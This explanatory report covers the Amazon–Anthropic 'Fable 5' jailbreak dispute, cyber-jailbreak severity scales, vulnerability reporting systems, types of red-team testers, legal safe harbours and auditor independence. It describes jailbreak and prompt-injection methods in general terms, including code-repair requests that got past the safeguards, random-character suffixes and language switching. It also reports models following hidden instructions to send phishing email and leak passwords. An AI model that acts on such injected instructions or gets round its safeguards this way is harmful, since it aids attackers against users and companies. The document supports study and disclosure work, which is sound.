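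They also complained about how Anthropic responded. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to Anthropic denies that the company refused to resolve the issue, and Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved the release. Trust was already low. A couple of weeks earlier, officials had threatened export controls when they learned that a foreign company they linked to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. Anthropic cut off that access.

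Some people suspected a political motive. The administration had been fighting Anthropic over military use of its models, and Senator Mark Warner publicly questioned whether national security was the real reason. A White House official told Axios that the Pentagon dispute was unrelated. Lawyers also doubted the order because export rules do not generally cover remote access, which is how people use these models.

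The public evidence on the technical question favours Anthropic, although most of it comes from Anthropic. The best evidence for the other side is that Amazon raised the alarm even though it has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and had good reason to keep quiet. But Jassy's worry about every leading model is consistent with both sides' views.

The order also covered Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards by design, so a weakness in Fable's safeguards cannot have been the only reason for it. The government seems to have worried about who could reach the underlying model and whether Anthropic would act quickly when something went wrong. The terms of the settlement fit this. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters report that Anthropic promised to tell the government about malicious activity and to work with it on protocols for future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the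 licence requirement.

### What outsiders still can't check

Neither Amazon nor Anthropic has published the Amazon report, and the government has not published the evaluation that Kessler described. By Anthropic's account, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation later tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, but those results are not public either. Strong safeguards can still have a flaw, so the researchers' finding doesn't show that the order was a mistake.

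Amazon's reason for testing Fable 5 is also unclear. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model* cites one report that the government had asked for Amazon's feedback, and another that officials suspected a China-linked group of having already used the method. The second claim would matter a good deal, because it would mean a likely attacker thought the method worth using. Nobody has given evidence for it, and Anthropic disputes it.

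### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

After the dispute, Anthropic divided jailbreaks into three kinds. A *minor* jailbreak gets the model to answer something inside the safety margin, which the classifiers would block only as a precaution. A *narrow harmful* jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a *universal* jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic put every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June in the minor group.

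Universal jailbreaks are usually the worst, because an attack on a company's network takes many steps and a criminal needs help with most of them. They still turn up in the best-defended models. FAR.AI's automated and expert searches found none in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that somebody has found one that got it to help with cyberattacks. Gleave runs FAR.AI.

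Breadth alone is a poor guide to severity, though. A jailbreak that works on every hacking subject but yields only elementary advice gives an attacker little beyond what a search engine offers. One that helps attack only a single program could be a disaster if the program runs on millions of computers and the exploited flaw is new. Testers who report only whether they found a universal jailbreak would miss the second kind.

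### From Anthropic's criteria to an industry scale

On June 30, Anthropic proposed scoring each jailbreak on four criteria. *Capability gain* is roughly how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do. *Breadth* is how many kinds of attack it helps with. *Ease of weaponization* is how little work it takes to turn it into a real attack, and *discoverability* is how easily an attacker could learn it.

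Anthropic published a fuller draft in July, after working on it with its Glasswing partners. The four scores add up to a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0. Otherwise, reviewers may raise the total but not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak had exposed a serious new flaw in widely used software, or if no fix was likely soon.

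In November, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, released the first version of its own scale. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, it also has four criteria, each scored from 0 to 3. Capability gain and capability scope describe how serious the jailbreak is, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery describe how likely somebody is to use it. The scores combine into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and limits how far the other scores can change the rating. The Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the scale before then.

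### Scoring the Amazon finding

The Forum has not published a score for the Amazon finding. The last column of the table is an estimate from the public accounts.

| Criterion | What 0 means | What 3 means | The Amazon finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models and tools | About as capable as the model without safeguards | 0 for the flaws in the report; unknown for harder ones |
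| Capability scope | Works for one action or target only | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack without redesign | 1, or perhaps 2 |
| Ease of deployment | A knowledgeable person has to steer it | A novice gets an automated attack with little effort | 1 |
| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up | 2 on June 11; 3 soon afterwards |

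The score for scope depends on whether the exploit demonstration counts as a separate kind of activity. The method worked on several pieces of code, so it was not limited to one target, but finding flaws is a single kind of activity. A reviewer who counted writing an exploit as another kind might give scope a 2. Deployment scores low because the researchers had to do several steps by hand after the model answered, although making the request took no skill.

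The dispute over whether the jailbreak was dangerous made it easier to discover and use within days. The method was apparently unpublished before the dispute, but somebody would have stumbled on it because programmers make the same request every day. Anthropic then described it in half a sentence in its June 12 statement, and Fortune put it in a headline three days later.

Those three scores hardly matter if the capability gain is 0, because the Forum would then leave the finding to a platform's ordinary policies and standard security ratings. Anthropic's comparison supports a score of 0, but it covers only the flaws in Amazon's report. The researchers had chosen flaws that were already public or had planted their own, so their test can show that the safeguards let something through but not the most the model would do after that.

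A better test would ask Fable 5 to repair code containing flaws that Mythos 5 can find and other models can't. If Fable 5 repaired the flaws, the capability gain would be 2 or 3 and the government's alarm would look reasonable. If it missed them or refused, the gain would stay at 0. Anthropic says the method exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but has not published such a test.

### What a severity score leaves out

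The scale is an improvement on arguing by telephone. In June it would have shown both sides which fact they disagreed about, but it would not have settled the argument. Lutnick's letter was about foreign intelligence services getting hold of a model, and a score for one jailbreak doesn't measure that risk or whether a developer responds promptly. The Forum's first version also covers only cyberattacks, as Kumari notes in *Explained*, so it doesn't help with a jailbreak that reveals details of a biological weapon.

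Under the rule, a capability gain of zero overrides everything else. This leads to the conclusion Anthropic argued for in June, and Anthropic wrote the first draft, so there is reason to read the rule carefully. It is still sensible, because an attacker gains nothing from jailbreaking Fable 5 to do what an open-weight model already does.

The baseline also changes over time, which is a harder problem. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before then would have scored high, but today it would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw. As freely available models improve, more and more jailbreaks will score zero. OpenAI's researchers gave a similar warning about successive releases of open-weight models. A zero means only that the jailbreak adds little to attackers'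 existing capabilities, which may already be extensive.

At present, the developer usually scores findings, often using criteria that outsiders can't see. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that a company that advertises its model's resistance to attack has a reason to underrate a successful jailbreak. They want developers to publish their criteria and let an independent expert hear appeals.

### Where to report a flaw

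Jassy could raise Amazon's finding with the Treasury Secretary, but most people who find a jailbreak have no such contact. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given steps for building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with definite routes for reporting jailbreaks. Both run programmes that pay for findings related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and may not discuss a finding without the company's consent. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks it has fixed. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google prefers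 the feedback buttons in its products, which leave no room to explain how a jailbreak works.

After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic opened a much less restrictive way to report jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, run through HackerOne, a company that manages such reports. Anyone can submit one without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers may publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and they may tell other developers whose models have the same weakness. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, which may put off professional researchers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic loosened its rules for cyberattacks but not for weapons because of outside pressure over Fable 5, since the risk from weapons is no smaller.

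The difference also shows why a report of a jailbreak may never reach every company whose models it affects. FAR.AI observed in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) that an attacker whom one model refuses can move on to the next. Someone reporting a flaw usually has to fill in a new form for each company.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 of these reporting systems. Only three accepted anonymous reports. One form had seven fields and another had 53. To identify the model, most asked only for its name, although a developer also needs to know the version and whether the person used it through a website or another company's product. The forms defined flaws differently, and few warned people that some evidence, such as sexual images of children, may be illegal to possess or send.

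FLARE-AI is the team's proposed replacement for this form-filling. It begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody could deliberately misuse it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the program gives guidance on the proper authorities and ends the ordinary process. Otherwise, the answers determine which questions come next. Only six fields are compulsory. The program then produces a machine-readable report and suggests recipients, from the developers of the affected models to public databases of AI incidents. The reporter chooses the recipients or downloads the report and sends it by hand.

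FLARE-AI could have sent Amazon's finding to the developers of every model that shared the behaviour, but it would not have shown them how serious the finding was, and it cannot make a company reply. Longpre and colleagues improved the forms after trying early versions with researchers who had found real flaws, but they have not yet measured whether the system produces more reports or faster fixes. They also acknowledge that a central store of flaws would be a target for thieves, so FLARE-AI does not keep one.

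### Publication and secrecy

The case for secrecy is strongest while a jailbreak still works. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram has been training members to jailbreak models for help with weapons and planning attacks. Such a group can immediately use a working method posted on social media, while the developer needs time to build a fix. Some outputs, such as directions for a chemical weapon, remain dangerous long after the jailbreak has been fixed.

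But permanent secrecy protects the company more than the public. Customers can't compare products, other developers don't learn that their models have the same weakness, and officials hear about a flaw only through personal contacts, such as someone who knows a cabinet secretary. A researcher who feels cheated may also publish in anger or sell the method.

Software security settled on a compromise decades ago. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the maker privately, waits a fixed period while the maker prepares a fix, and then publishes. Since 1988 a centre at Carnegie Mellon University has passed reports between researchers and companies on roughly these terms. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house to do this for jailbreaks. It would notify every affected developer at once, grade the finding, and later publish how common jailbreaks were and how long each company took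 to fix them. Researchers could describe their work in general terms but would keep full prompts and harmful answers private.

This should work well for hosted models, whose developers can fix a flaw for all users at once. The Fable 5 classifier took less than three weeks, even under unusual pressure. Google objects that jailbreaks need long-term work across many teams. That is probably true for some, so a single deadline for every flaw would be a mistake. On an open-weight model, the waiting period achieves little because nobody can repair the copies already downloaded, and publication does less extra harm.

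Developers already share some findings privately. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* describes a voluntary agreement under which companies exchange information on vulnerabilities and threats. But Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass flaw reports to their competitors. Both accounts may be true, because outsiders can't see how much the companies exchange. Publishing the number of reports shared each year would show this without helping any attacker.

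Secrecy protected very little in the Fable 5 case. The method was public from the first day, and the new classifier now blocks most attempts to use it. Some of the flaws were already known and the rest were planted. Amazon could publish its report with the exploit code removed, and other researchers could then do the harder work of testing what the method unlocks. The government may have better reasons to withhold its evaluation, especially if it draws on intelligence. But Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee that questioned Kessler, complained that major policy now comes in private letters to single companies. The next developer to receive one will know that the government can act within a day, but not what kind of jailbreak is serious enough to make it act.

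## Who does the testing

Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards within days of its release, although other testers had already spent thousands of hours on the model. Different people find different faults, partly because they have different access to a model and different ideas of what could go wrong.

### First, second and third parties

Longpre and colleagues sort testers by how independent they are of the developer. First-party testers are the developer's staff, second-party testers are outsiders the developer hires, and third-party testers work independently. Third-party testers have no stake in the result, and there are far more of them than any company could employ, with a wider range of expertise. They can also start on a new problem without waiting for a contract. Longpre and colleagues complain that policy debates overlook third-party testers and concentrate on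 what staff and contractors do before a model's release.

An organisation's position can change from job to job. FAR.AI was independent when it ranked four companies' safeguards for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), but it would be a second party if one of those companies hired it to run the same test. Government institutes fall in between, since developers invite them in and give them early access but do not employ them.

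| Tester | Usual position | What they can normally see |
|---|---|---|
| In-house team | First party | Everything, including parameters, settings, logs and unguarded versions |
| Specialist firm | Second party if hired, third if not | Whatever the contract allows, or else the public product |
| Subject experts | Second party | The model's replies, sometimes before release |
| Paid crowd | Second party, through the firm that runs the contest | The model's replies |
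| Government institute | Between second and third | Some unreleased models, and secret information about likely attackers |
| Rival company | Third party | The public product |
| Public event | Depends on the organiser | A model that its developer has volunteered, for a few days |
| Uninvited outsider | Third party | The public product, or the parameters of an open-weight model |

### In-house teams and specialist firms

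An in-house team can find the cause of a failure as well as the failure itself. In August 2024 the Allen Institute for AI, a research organisation, let hackers at the DEF CON conference attack its language model OLMo. According to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), the institute's staff noticed while sorting the hackers' reports that a separate filter wasn't blocking harmful requests outright, as they had expected. It sent each one back to OLMo with an added instruction to refuse, which made jailbreaks easier. The hackers could exploit this weakness, but they couldn't see the setting that caused it.

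The staff might never have looked at the setting if outsiders hadn't attacked the model. People who build a system know how it is supposed to work, so they may not check whether it does. In-house teams are also small for the job. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) argued in a 2024 proposal to Congress that a few corporate safety staff can't cover every risk of a general-purpose model, but thousands of university researchers could examine the risks thoroughly.

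Specialist firms bring experience from other clients. OpenAI became Gray Swan's first customer less than a month after the firm opened, and used its technology to test whether the o1 models would produce violent content and malicious code. According to Forbes, the data company Snowflake now uses Gray Swan's software to test the AI agents it sells. The software looks for prompt injections, such as one that would make an agent email a company's private earnings figures to an attacker.

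A hired firm tests what its client asks it to test, and the client may not ask it to check the client's own measurements. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer only 25% on having outsiders repeat its evaluations. The developer had promised external red-teaming, but not outside checks of its benchmarks or uplift studies. A firm with many clients can also make the same mistake for all of them, as Irregular did when its misconfigured tests let several developers' models reach the internet.

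### Subject experts and paid crowds

One of the DEF CON hackers, who wasn't a lawyer, later described the event for CSET. The hacker collected common misunderstandings of the law and tried to get OLMo to agree with them. This worked well, but the hacker had to read every reply closely to judge whether it was wrong. Asking about laws that don't exist was easier. OLMo readily summarised an imaginary Nevada bill on "AI sanitation" and supplied a bill number. Any summary of an imaginary bill must be false, so a tester doesn't need legal training to know it's wrong.

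This approach won the prize for the best single submission, but it catches only the crudest errors. A subtle misreading of a real law is more likely to fool a client, and only a lawyer can reliably spot one. The hacker concluded that anyone who wants a model to give legal advice will need a panel of lawyers to design the tests and judge the answers. The pharmacy likewise needs pharmacists, since its filter passed the methotrexate advice that a pharmacist recognised as deadly.

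Subject experts may know little about how to get past a refusal, and could report that a model is safe because it declined a direct question. In Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Ahmad of OpenAI says that the company's red-teaming network looks for new risks, while specialists, including government institutes, assess particular subjects. OpenAI also funds independent research.

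Paid crowds are good at finding new ways past a model's refusals. Gray Swan runs the Arena, a website where people compete for prizes by attacking AI models. Gray Swan's *Test Safety at Scale* reports over 23,000 testers and claims that their range of cultures, languages and ways of thinking produces attacks that no internal team could.

The claim comes from an advertisement, but the Arena's contests give it some support. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped analyse one of them. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts at prompt injection against 13 leading models, and that at least one attempt succeeded against each model.

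Kameron Bettridge, a 23-year-old security engineer at the games company Blizzard Entertainment, has entered more than 1,000 Arena challenges. Forbes reports that he once had to make models reveal medical records and recite the full lyrics of "Hotel California". He started because he found it funny to watch a model fail. He earned $10,000 in almost a year.

Contestants look for whatever the organisers will pay for. In a contest it ran with Britain's AISI, Gray Swan offered prizes for breaking the most models and for being first to break a particular one. It also rewarded people who found models refusing harmless requests, which most attackers would have no reason to report. Even a large crowd will probably miss a harm that has no prize, such as slightly bad advice that accumulates over months.

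### Government institutes and rival companies

Government institutes can test unreleased models and draw on secret intelligence about who might misuse them. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic gave access to their models to government researchers, who found many previously unknown weaknesses and methods of attack.

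An institute can also compare models from companies that would not cooperate on testing. CAISI found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were more likely than leading American ones to follow hidden instructions to send phishing emails, run malicious software and hand over users' passwords. DeepSeek has published the parameters of many of its models, so testers don't need the company's cooperation.

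CAISI describes its mission as measuring and improving the security of AI systems. Harms that have little to do with security, such as poor advice from a chatbot to grieving people, could easily fall outside that mission.

Rival companies know from their own work where safeguards tend to fail, and CAISI's analysis suggests this knowledge is useful for testing other companies' models. Attacks that beat the most robust models in the contest were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. A developer with strong safeguards can therefore learn about weaknesses in its competitors' models from successful attacks on its own.

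The Amazon report on Fable 5 is the best-known case of one AI company testing another's model, although Amazon was also a major investor in Anthropic. Rivals have reasons to exaggerate what they find, and they may share blind spots if they train their models in similar ways. CAISI found that some families of attack worked across many models, possibly because the models shared a weakness in how they follow instructions. Rivals can also fund testing together, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did when they co-sponsored the contest that Gray Swan ran with AISI.

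### Public events and uninvited outsiders

DEF CON's 2024 challenge, Generative Red Team 2, was the second in the series that began with the White House event. This time the organisers asked hackers to disprove the claims in a *model card*, a document that sets out what a model is for and how well it performs, rather than find isolated jailbreaks. According to OLMo's card, for example, the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. A single offensive answer wouldn't disprove that, so a hacker had to show that the model failed more than 5% of the time.

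Over two days, 495 people submitted 200 reports and won $7,400 of the $10,000 available. Most reports were about getting past the safeguards, and the judges sent most of these back because they showed a single failure instead of a pattern. The most useful finding came from the hacker who asked about imaginary laws and showed that OLMo should not be used for legal advice, although its card implied that it was suitable for all common uses. The institute added a warning to the card. McGregor and colleagues think the warning makes responsible users less likely to repeat the mistake of lawyers who had filed court papers citing cases that chatbots made up.

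The judges' capacity limited what the event could find. Judging each report took about as much work as reviewing a small scientific paper, and some reports needed legal experts. On the second day, the organisers began requiring reports in English because the judges had trouble judging replies in other languages. One hacker's first successful attack had depended on switching between languages, so the rule excluded a weakness that a real attacker could still use. McGregor and colleagues admit that they coped partly because the hackers had similar backgrounds. The wider public would notice more kinds of harm, but their reports would be harder to judge.

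*Red Teaming in the Public Interest*, which draws on 26 interviews and observations at three public events, objects that such events let people test a system only after a company has built it and made the important decisions. It argues that the events are useful mainly for teaching people how AI systems fail. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) notes that many people support large public tests but few have tried to run one.

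Nobody tells uninvited outsiders what to look for. In 2023 Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter, professors at Carnegie Mellon University, discovered that adding a string of random characters to a request could get it past the safeguards of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. The flaw, which the companies have since fixed, gave the professors the idea for Gray Swan.

Outsiders usually can't tell whether the model or a filter failed, or what caused a fault. Many also don't know where to report what they find. Longpre and colleagues met experienced AI researchers who had never heard of OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting routes, and they think this confusion leads some people to post jailbreaks on social media.

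### The dispute over skills

People disagree about whether red-teaming an AI model is a kind of security work. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* argues that it is, because real attackers don't care whether a weakness is in the model or the software around it. The paper draws on an earlier review of published red-teaming work. None of the 69 computer security papers in that review described an attack on an AI component. All 99 AI papers did, but none reported routine security steps such as agreeing terms beforehand or scanning the system for weak points, so each group missed part of the system.

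Merging the two would also give AI testers existing tools and procedures for reporting flaws. Opponents reply that AI is a different kind of technology and that borrowed rules could hold back a fast-changing field. They would prefer separate centres to handle reports of AI flaws and separate reward programmes for the people who find them.

Other critics think security training leaves out the hardest question, which is what counts as harm and who decides. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* argues that people's everyday experience of AI should shape the answer before a system is finished. Majumdar and colleagues add that some effects, such as changes in how users behave or in the work available to them, appear only after long use by many kinds of people. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the people most affected help decide what to test. Red-teamers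 would then look for failures, and trials with ordinary users would show how common those failures are.

The DEF CON results support both sides. A security engineer found ways to get past OLMo's filter systematically, which probably required thinking like an attacker. Someone with a background in policy research found the legal-advice problem after asking which uses could hurt people.

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* recommends that security teams consult psychologists or sociologists about harms to people's wellbeing, and chemists or virologists about weapons, but only if the goals of the test include such harms. Somebody has to set those goals, and if only security specialists write the threat model, they may omit harms that an outside adviser would recognise. People who know the affected communities are therefore most useful at the planning stage. Security specialists can do most of the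 attacking, since a chatbot that harms nobody in ordinary use can still leak its users' records to a stranger.

### Pay and disturbing material

Most people in a paid crowd earn little or nothing. Gray Swan split the AISI contest's $171,800 prize pool among 161 of the thousands of participants. That averages about $1,070 per winner, or less than ten cents for each of the 1.8 million attempts. The ten best also got fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and AISI. Bettridge's $10,000 works out to no more than $10 per challenge, and he could afford to work for that because he had a full-time job.

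The attacks are worth more to Gray Swan than the prizes suggest, because the company uses them to train Shade, its automated attacker, and Cygnal, its filter. Forbes describes this human data as the company's advantage, and investors recently valued the company at $200 million. In October 2026 Gray Swan announced a $300,000 challenge meant to attract people of all backgrounds. The challenge should raise the total paid but may not raise what a typical contestant gets.

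Pay is unpredictable as well as low. At DEF CON, the judges introduced $50 prizes for single failures on the first day, but by the evening had excluded jailbreaks because people could mass-produce them. The security engineer was frustrated, but later won $2,350, almost a third of the total paid out. Members of OpenAI's vetted network may work as little as five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop, so few could live on it. Many of the hobbyists whom Inie and colleagues interviewed attacked models without pay.

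Testers may also have to read detailed descriptions of violence, abuse or suicide, including those the model produces when an attack succeeds. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* compares this risk to the one faced by content moderators, who review posts for social-media companies. It recommends limiting testers' exposure and offering them recovery services. The paper bases this advice on that comparison, not on measurements of testers' health.

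An employer can rotate its testers and pay for counselling. A contestant working alone at home may have neither, and has a financial reason to keep trying until the model writes something terrible. Software could read most of the replies first, but people would still have to check its judgements. Salaried testers have problems too, including the launch deadlines and pressure from managers that Ren, Cheon and Li's interviewees described.

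### Legal protection for uninvited testers

Uninvited testers have no authorisation, so the law may treat them as attackers. In the United States, the main worry is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for security research done in good faith. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, published in August 2026, points out that this policy gives researchers no right they could enforce in court. Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of HackerOne, told CyberScoop that the policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research. Getting a chatbot to write racist stories, for instance, may not count as security research.

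A separate copyright exemption lets security researchers bypass digital locks, but it offers no defence under other laws, and officials review it every three years. A company can also sue a tester or close their account.

By August 2026, legislators in seven states had proposed ten bills on the most advanced AI, and four had become law. None of the ten protects independent testing or makes testers liable. Most require large developers to plan for cyberattacks carried out by AI or with its help, which may give developers another reason to refuse any request that looks like hacking. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* presents this effect as an inference, and the laws do not require such refusals. If the inference is right, outsiders will find it harder to use one company's model to test another's, as many automated attacks do.

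Researchers have proposed a *safe harbour*, a promise that people who test in good faith and follow stated conditions will not be punished. In March 2024, more than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for one. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third Party AI Research* explains that people who test ordinary software were already protected by company promises, established customs for reporting flaws and the Justice Department's policy, while people who test AI models for safety had no comparable protection.

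*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a safe harbour that would protect testers from lawsuits and from losing their accounts, but only if they had followed published rules of engagement. Because a criminal could claim to be a researcher, anyone who claimed protection would have to show that they had met the conditions, and a court or other body could decide afterwards whether they had. Honest testers couldn't be sure they were protected until somebody challenged them, so the conditions need to be clear.

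Companies don't have to wait for legislation to publish permission to test, a place to send findings and a promise not to retaliate. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) launched a standard promise of this kind for AI research. A company that adopts it agrees not to take legal action and to support researchers if somebody else brings a claim over authorised work. But the promise covers only companies that adopt it, and testers most need protection from companies that don't.

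Rules written for ordinary software may also work badly for AI. CyberScoop reported in January that Anthropic's disclosure policy told researchers to do only the minimum needed to prove that a vulnerability exists. One demonstration is often enough for a software bug, but the DEF CON judges wanted hundreds of samples before accepting that OLMo had a serious flaw. Anyone who collected that many from a commercial chatbot could look like an attacker. A safe harbour for AI has to allow repeated attempts, perhaps up to a stated number.

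Legislators could also remove the pressure on developers to refuse researchers' requests. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* suggests adding a sentence to each bill stating that nothing in the bill requires developers to restrict good-faith research on systems the user is authorised to test. It also recommends that developers publish how they vet researchers, so that people without a university or company behind them can qualify.

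### Choosing testers for ordinary and hostile tests

For an ordinary test of a product like the pharmacy's chatbot, most of the testers should be subject experts and people who resemble the customers. The most likely harm is a believable wrong answer, which a typical customer's question will bring out and an expert will recognise. In-house staff need to check the settings and make repairs, and one or two skilled attackers, or an automated one, can look for ways to misuse the product deliberately. A paid crowd makes more sense for a general-purpose model with millions of users, because some of those users will be as inventive as the crowd.

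A hostile test needs a small group of testers whom the developer can identify and hold to an agreement. In-house researchers are the best people to retrain a model to do harm, since they already have the parameters and equipment, and any copy sent elsewhere could be stolen. Government institutes are well placed to judge whether a model without safeguards would help to build a weapon, because some of the evidence is secret. A covert attack on the developer itself has to come from a specialist firm or a government team, because the company's own security staff are being tested.

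Crowds and public events are poorly suited to hostile tests because no organiser could keep an unguarded model secret among 23,000 people. Uninvited outsiders can't run an authorised hostile test of a hosted model, since only its owner can switch off the safeguards or permit an attack on its systems.

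## Who should control the tests: independence, access and pay

Outsiders can attack a released model whenever they like, but before release only the developer can give them access. The developer also decides how long they have, what they see and usually, through a contract, what they may publish. Evaluators told Axios in July 2026 that they now get days with a model where they once had weeks. They also said that they often share one connection to the model with other testers, and that a limit on requests stops them before they can finish a large test.

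Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says these problems arise because companies give access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he said. An evaluator who hopes for access to the next model has a reason to word a bad result gently or put off an awkward question. This can happen without anyone making a threat, and readers of the report can't tell whether it has. Miles Brundage, of the evaluation organisation AVERI, and dozens of co-authors point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers face similar pressure, since admitting to an incident can bring hostile press coverage.

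### Three views of who should be in charge

The case for leaving developers in charge is that their staff know the model best, have full access to it, and can start repairing a fault on the day they find it. Developers also suffer when a test goes wrong. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the Hugging Face breach brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Any outsider a company admits might also carry its methods to a competitor.

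President Trump is the most prominent supporter of this view. In September 2026, leaders of six companies signed a White House accord on AI safety. According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, Trump called the accord's standards "morally binding" and said he was seeing "tremendous self-policing". El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* reports that he has also ruled out federal regulation of AI. The law firm King & Spalding quotes a White House post rejecting government oversight of models on the grounds that it "would have chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

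A company may know about a fault and still not act on it. OpenAI's staff saw several warnings before the Hugging Face breach, but the tests continued. Brundage and his co-authors compare self-testing to the certification of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, where officials left too much of the checking to the manufacturer and commercial pressure overrode safety concerns.

Brundage's group wants independent auditors to check what developers claim. Companies already let accountants read confidential records and publish an opinion on them, so investors can rely on a company's accounts without seeing the records themselves. An AI auditor would do the same for a developer's safety claims. Auditors who work with several developers can also notice when one has a weakness that another has already fixed. Jay Clayton, who leads Trump's AI task force, has pointed to finance too, but he meant the way regulators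 such as the Federal Reserve developed risk models with the industry.

The best-known argument against private auditors also comes from finance. Enron and Wirecard collapsed in accounting scandals that their auditors had failed to prevent. Brundage and his co-authors blame such failures on auditors earning most of their money from a few large clients. There are very few leading AI developers, so their auditors could easily end up in the same position.

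CGTN (2026) quotes Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety campaign group, as saying that voluntary arrangements "are not enough" and that the government must be able to block the release of systems that threaten national security. An auditor can report that a model is dangerous, but only the law can force a developer to give auditors access or stop a release. Some tests also depend on secret intelligence about likely attackers.

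Brundage and his co-authors reply that governments struggle to hire and keep enough experts, and that AI changes faster than most agencies can. They also don't want one institution to control all AI oversight. The order that took Fable 5 offline illustrates this worry, since the government acted within a day on an evaluation it has never published.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because control over testing involves several separate powers. Developers are best placed to run everyday tests and fix what they find, but that doesn't justify letting them decide whether anyone else may examine their models. Only a government can compel access. Brundage's group partly accepts this division, and would have private firms do the audits while governments set minimum standards, accredit the firms and punish negligence. The harder question is whether a firm can judge a company fairly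 while the company is paying it.

### Rules for an independent auditor

Brundage and his co-authors take most of their rules from accounting and adapt them to a field with few experts. The rules cover both individual auditors and the firm that employs them.

Under a proposal published in January 2026, the person leading an audit could not directly own shares in the company being audited, but other team members could if they disclosed it. A complete ban would exclude many of the people who understand these systems, because they used to work for the developers and were partly paid in shares. Most of those developers were still private when the proposal appeared, so former staff could not sell their shares quickly.

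Anyone moving between a developer and an auditor would face a cooling-off period. This would keep people from auditing their recent colleagues or going easy on a company they hope to join. If a long period left too few experts, a recent employee could still answer a narrow technical question as a subcontractor. The lead auditor would have to sign the findings, partly so that nobody could act as a front for a subcontractor who did the real work. Accounting research has found that this kind of signature improves audits.

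All these ties would go into a public register, where readers of an audit could look up who had worked for whom. The audit firm would also have to keep its audits separate from any consulting and could not depend heavily on one client. Accountants often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees.

That limit is hard to meet in AI. A firm would need at least seven equal clients to get less than 15% of its fees from each, and at least 11 to get less than 10%. There may not be 11 frontier developers willing to pay for an audit. Brundage's group suggests that AI may need a higher threshold, or that auditors could take on other kinds of client.

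AEF-1, the first set of standards for evaluating frontier AI, already sets some rules on evaluators' independence and pay. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, which METR, RAND, AVERI and five other organisations founded in December 2025. Under AEF-1, an evaluator's payment can't depend on the result. Evaluators must disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer. They also choose their own methods and criteria for failure, instead of confirming that the developer's preferred tests give the result it wants.

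Suppose the pharmacy chain pays a firm $20,000 to test its chatbot under these terms. The firm gets the money whether it finds 30 dangerous replies or none, and it has to disclose that the chain is its biggest customer. It can count a wrong answer about a missed dose as a failure even if the chain's list covers only excessive doses. But the firm still knows that the chain can hire someone else next year.

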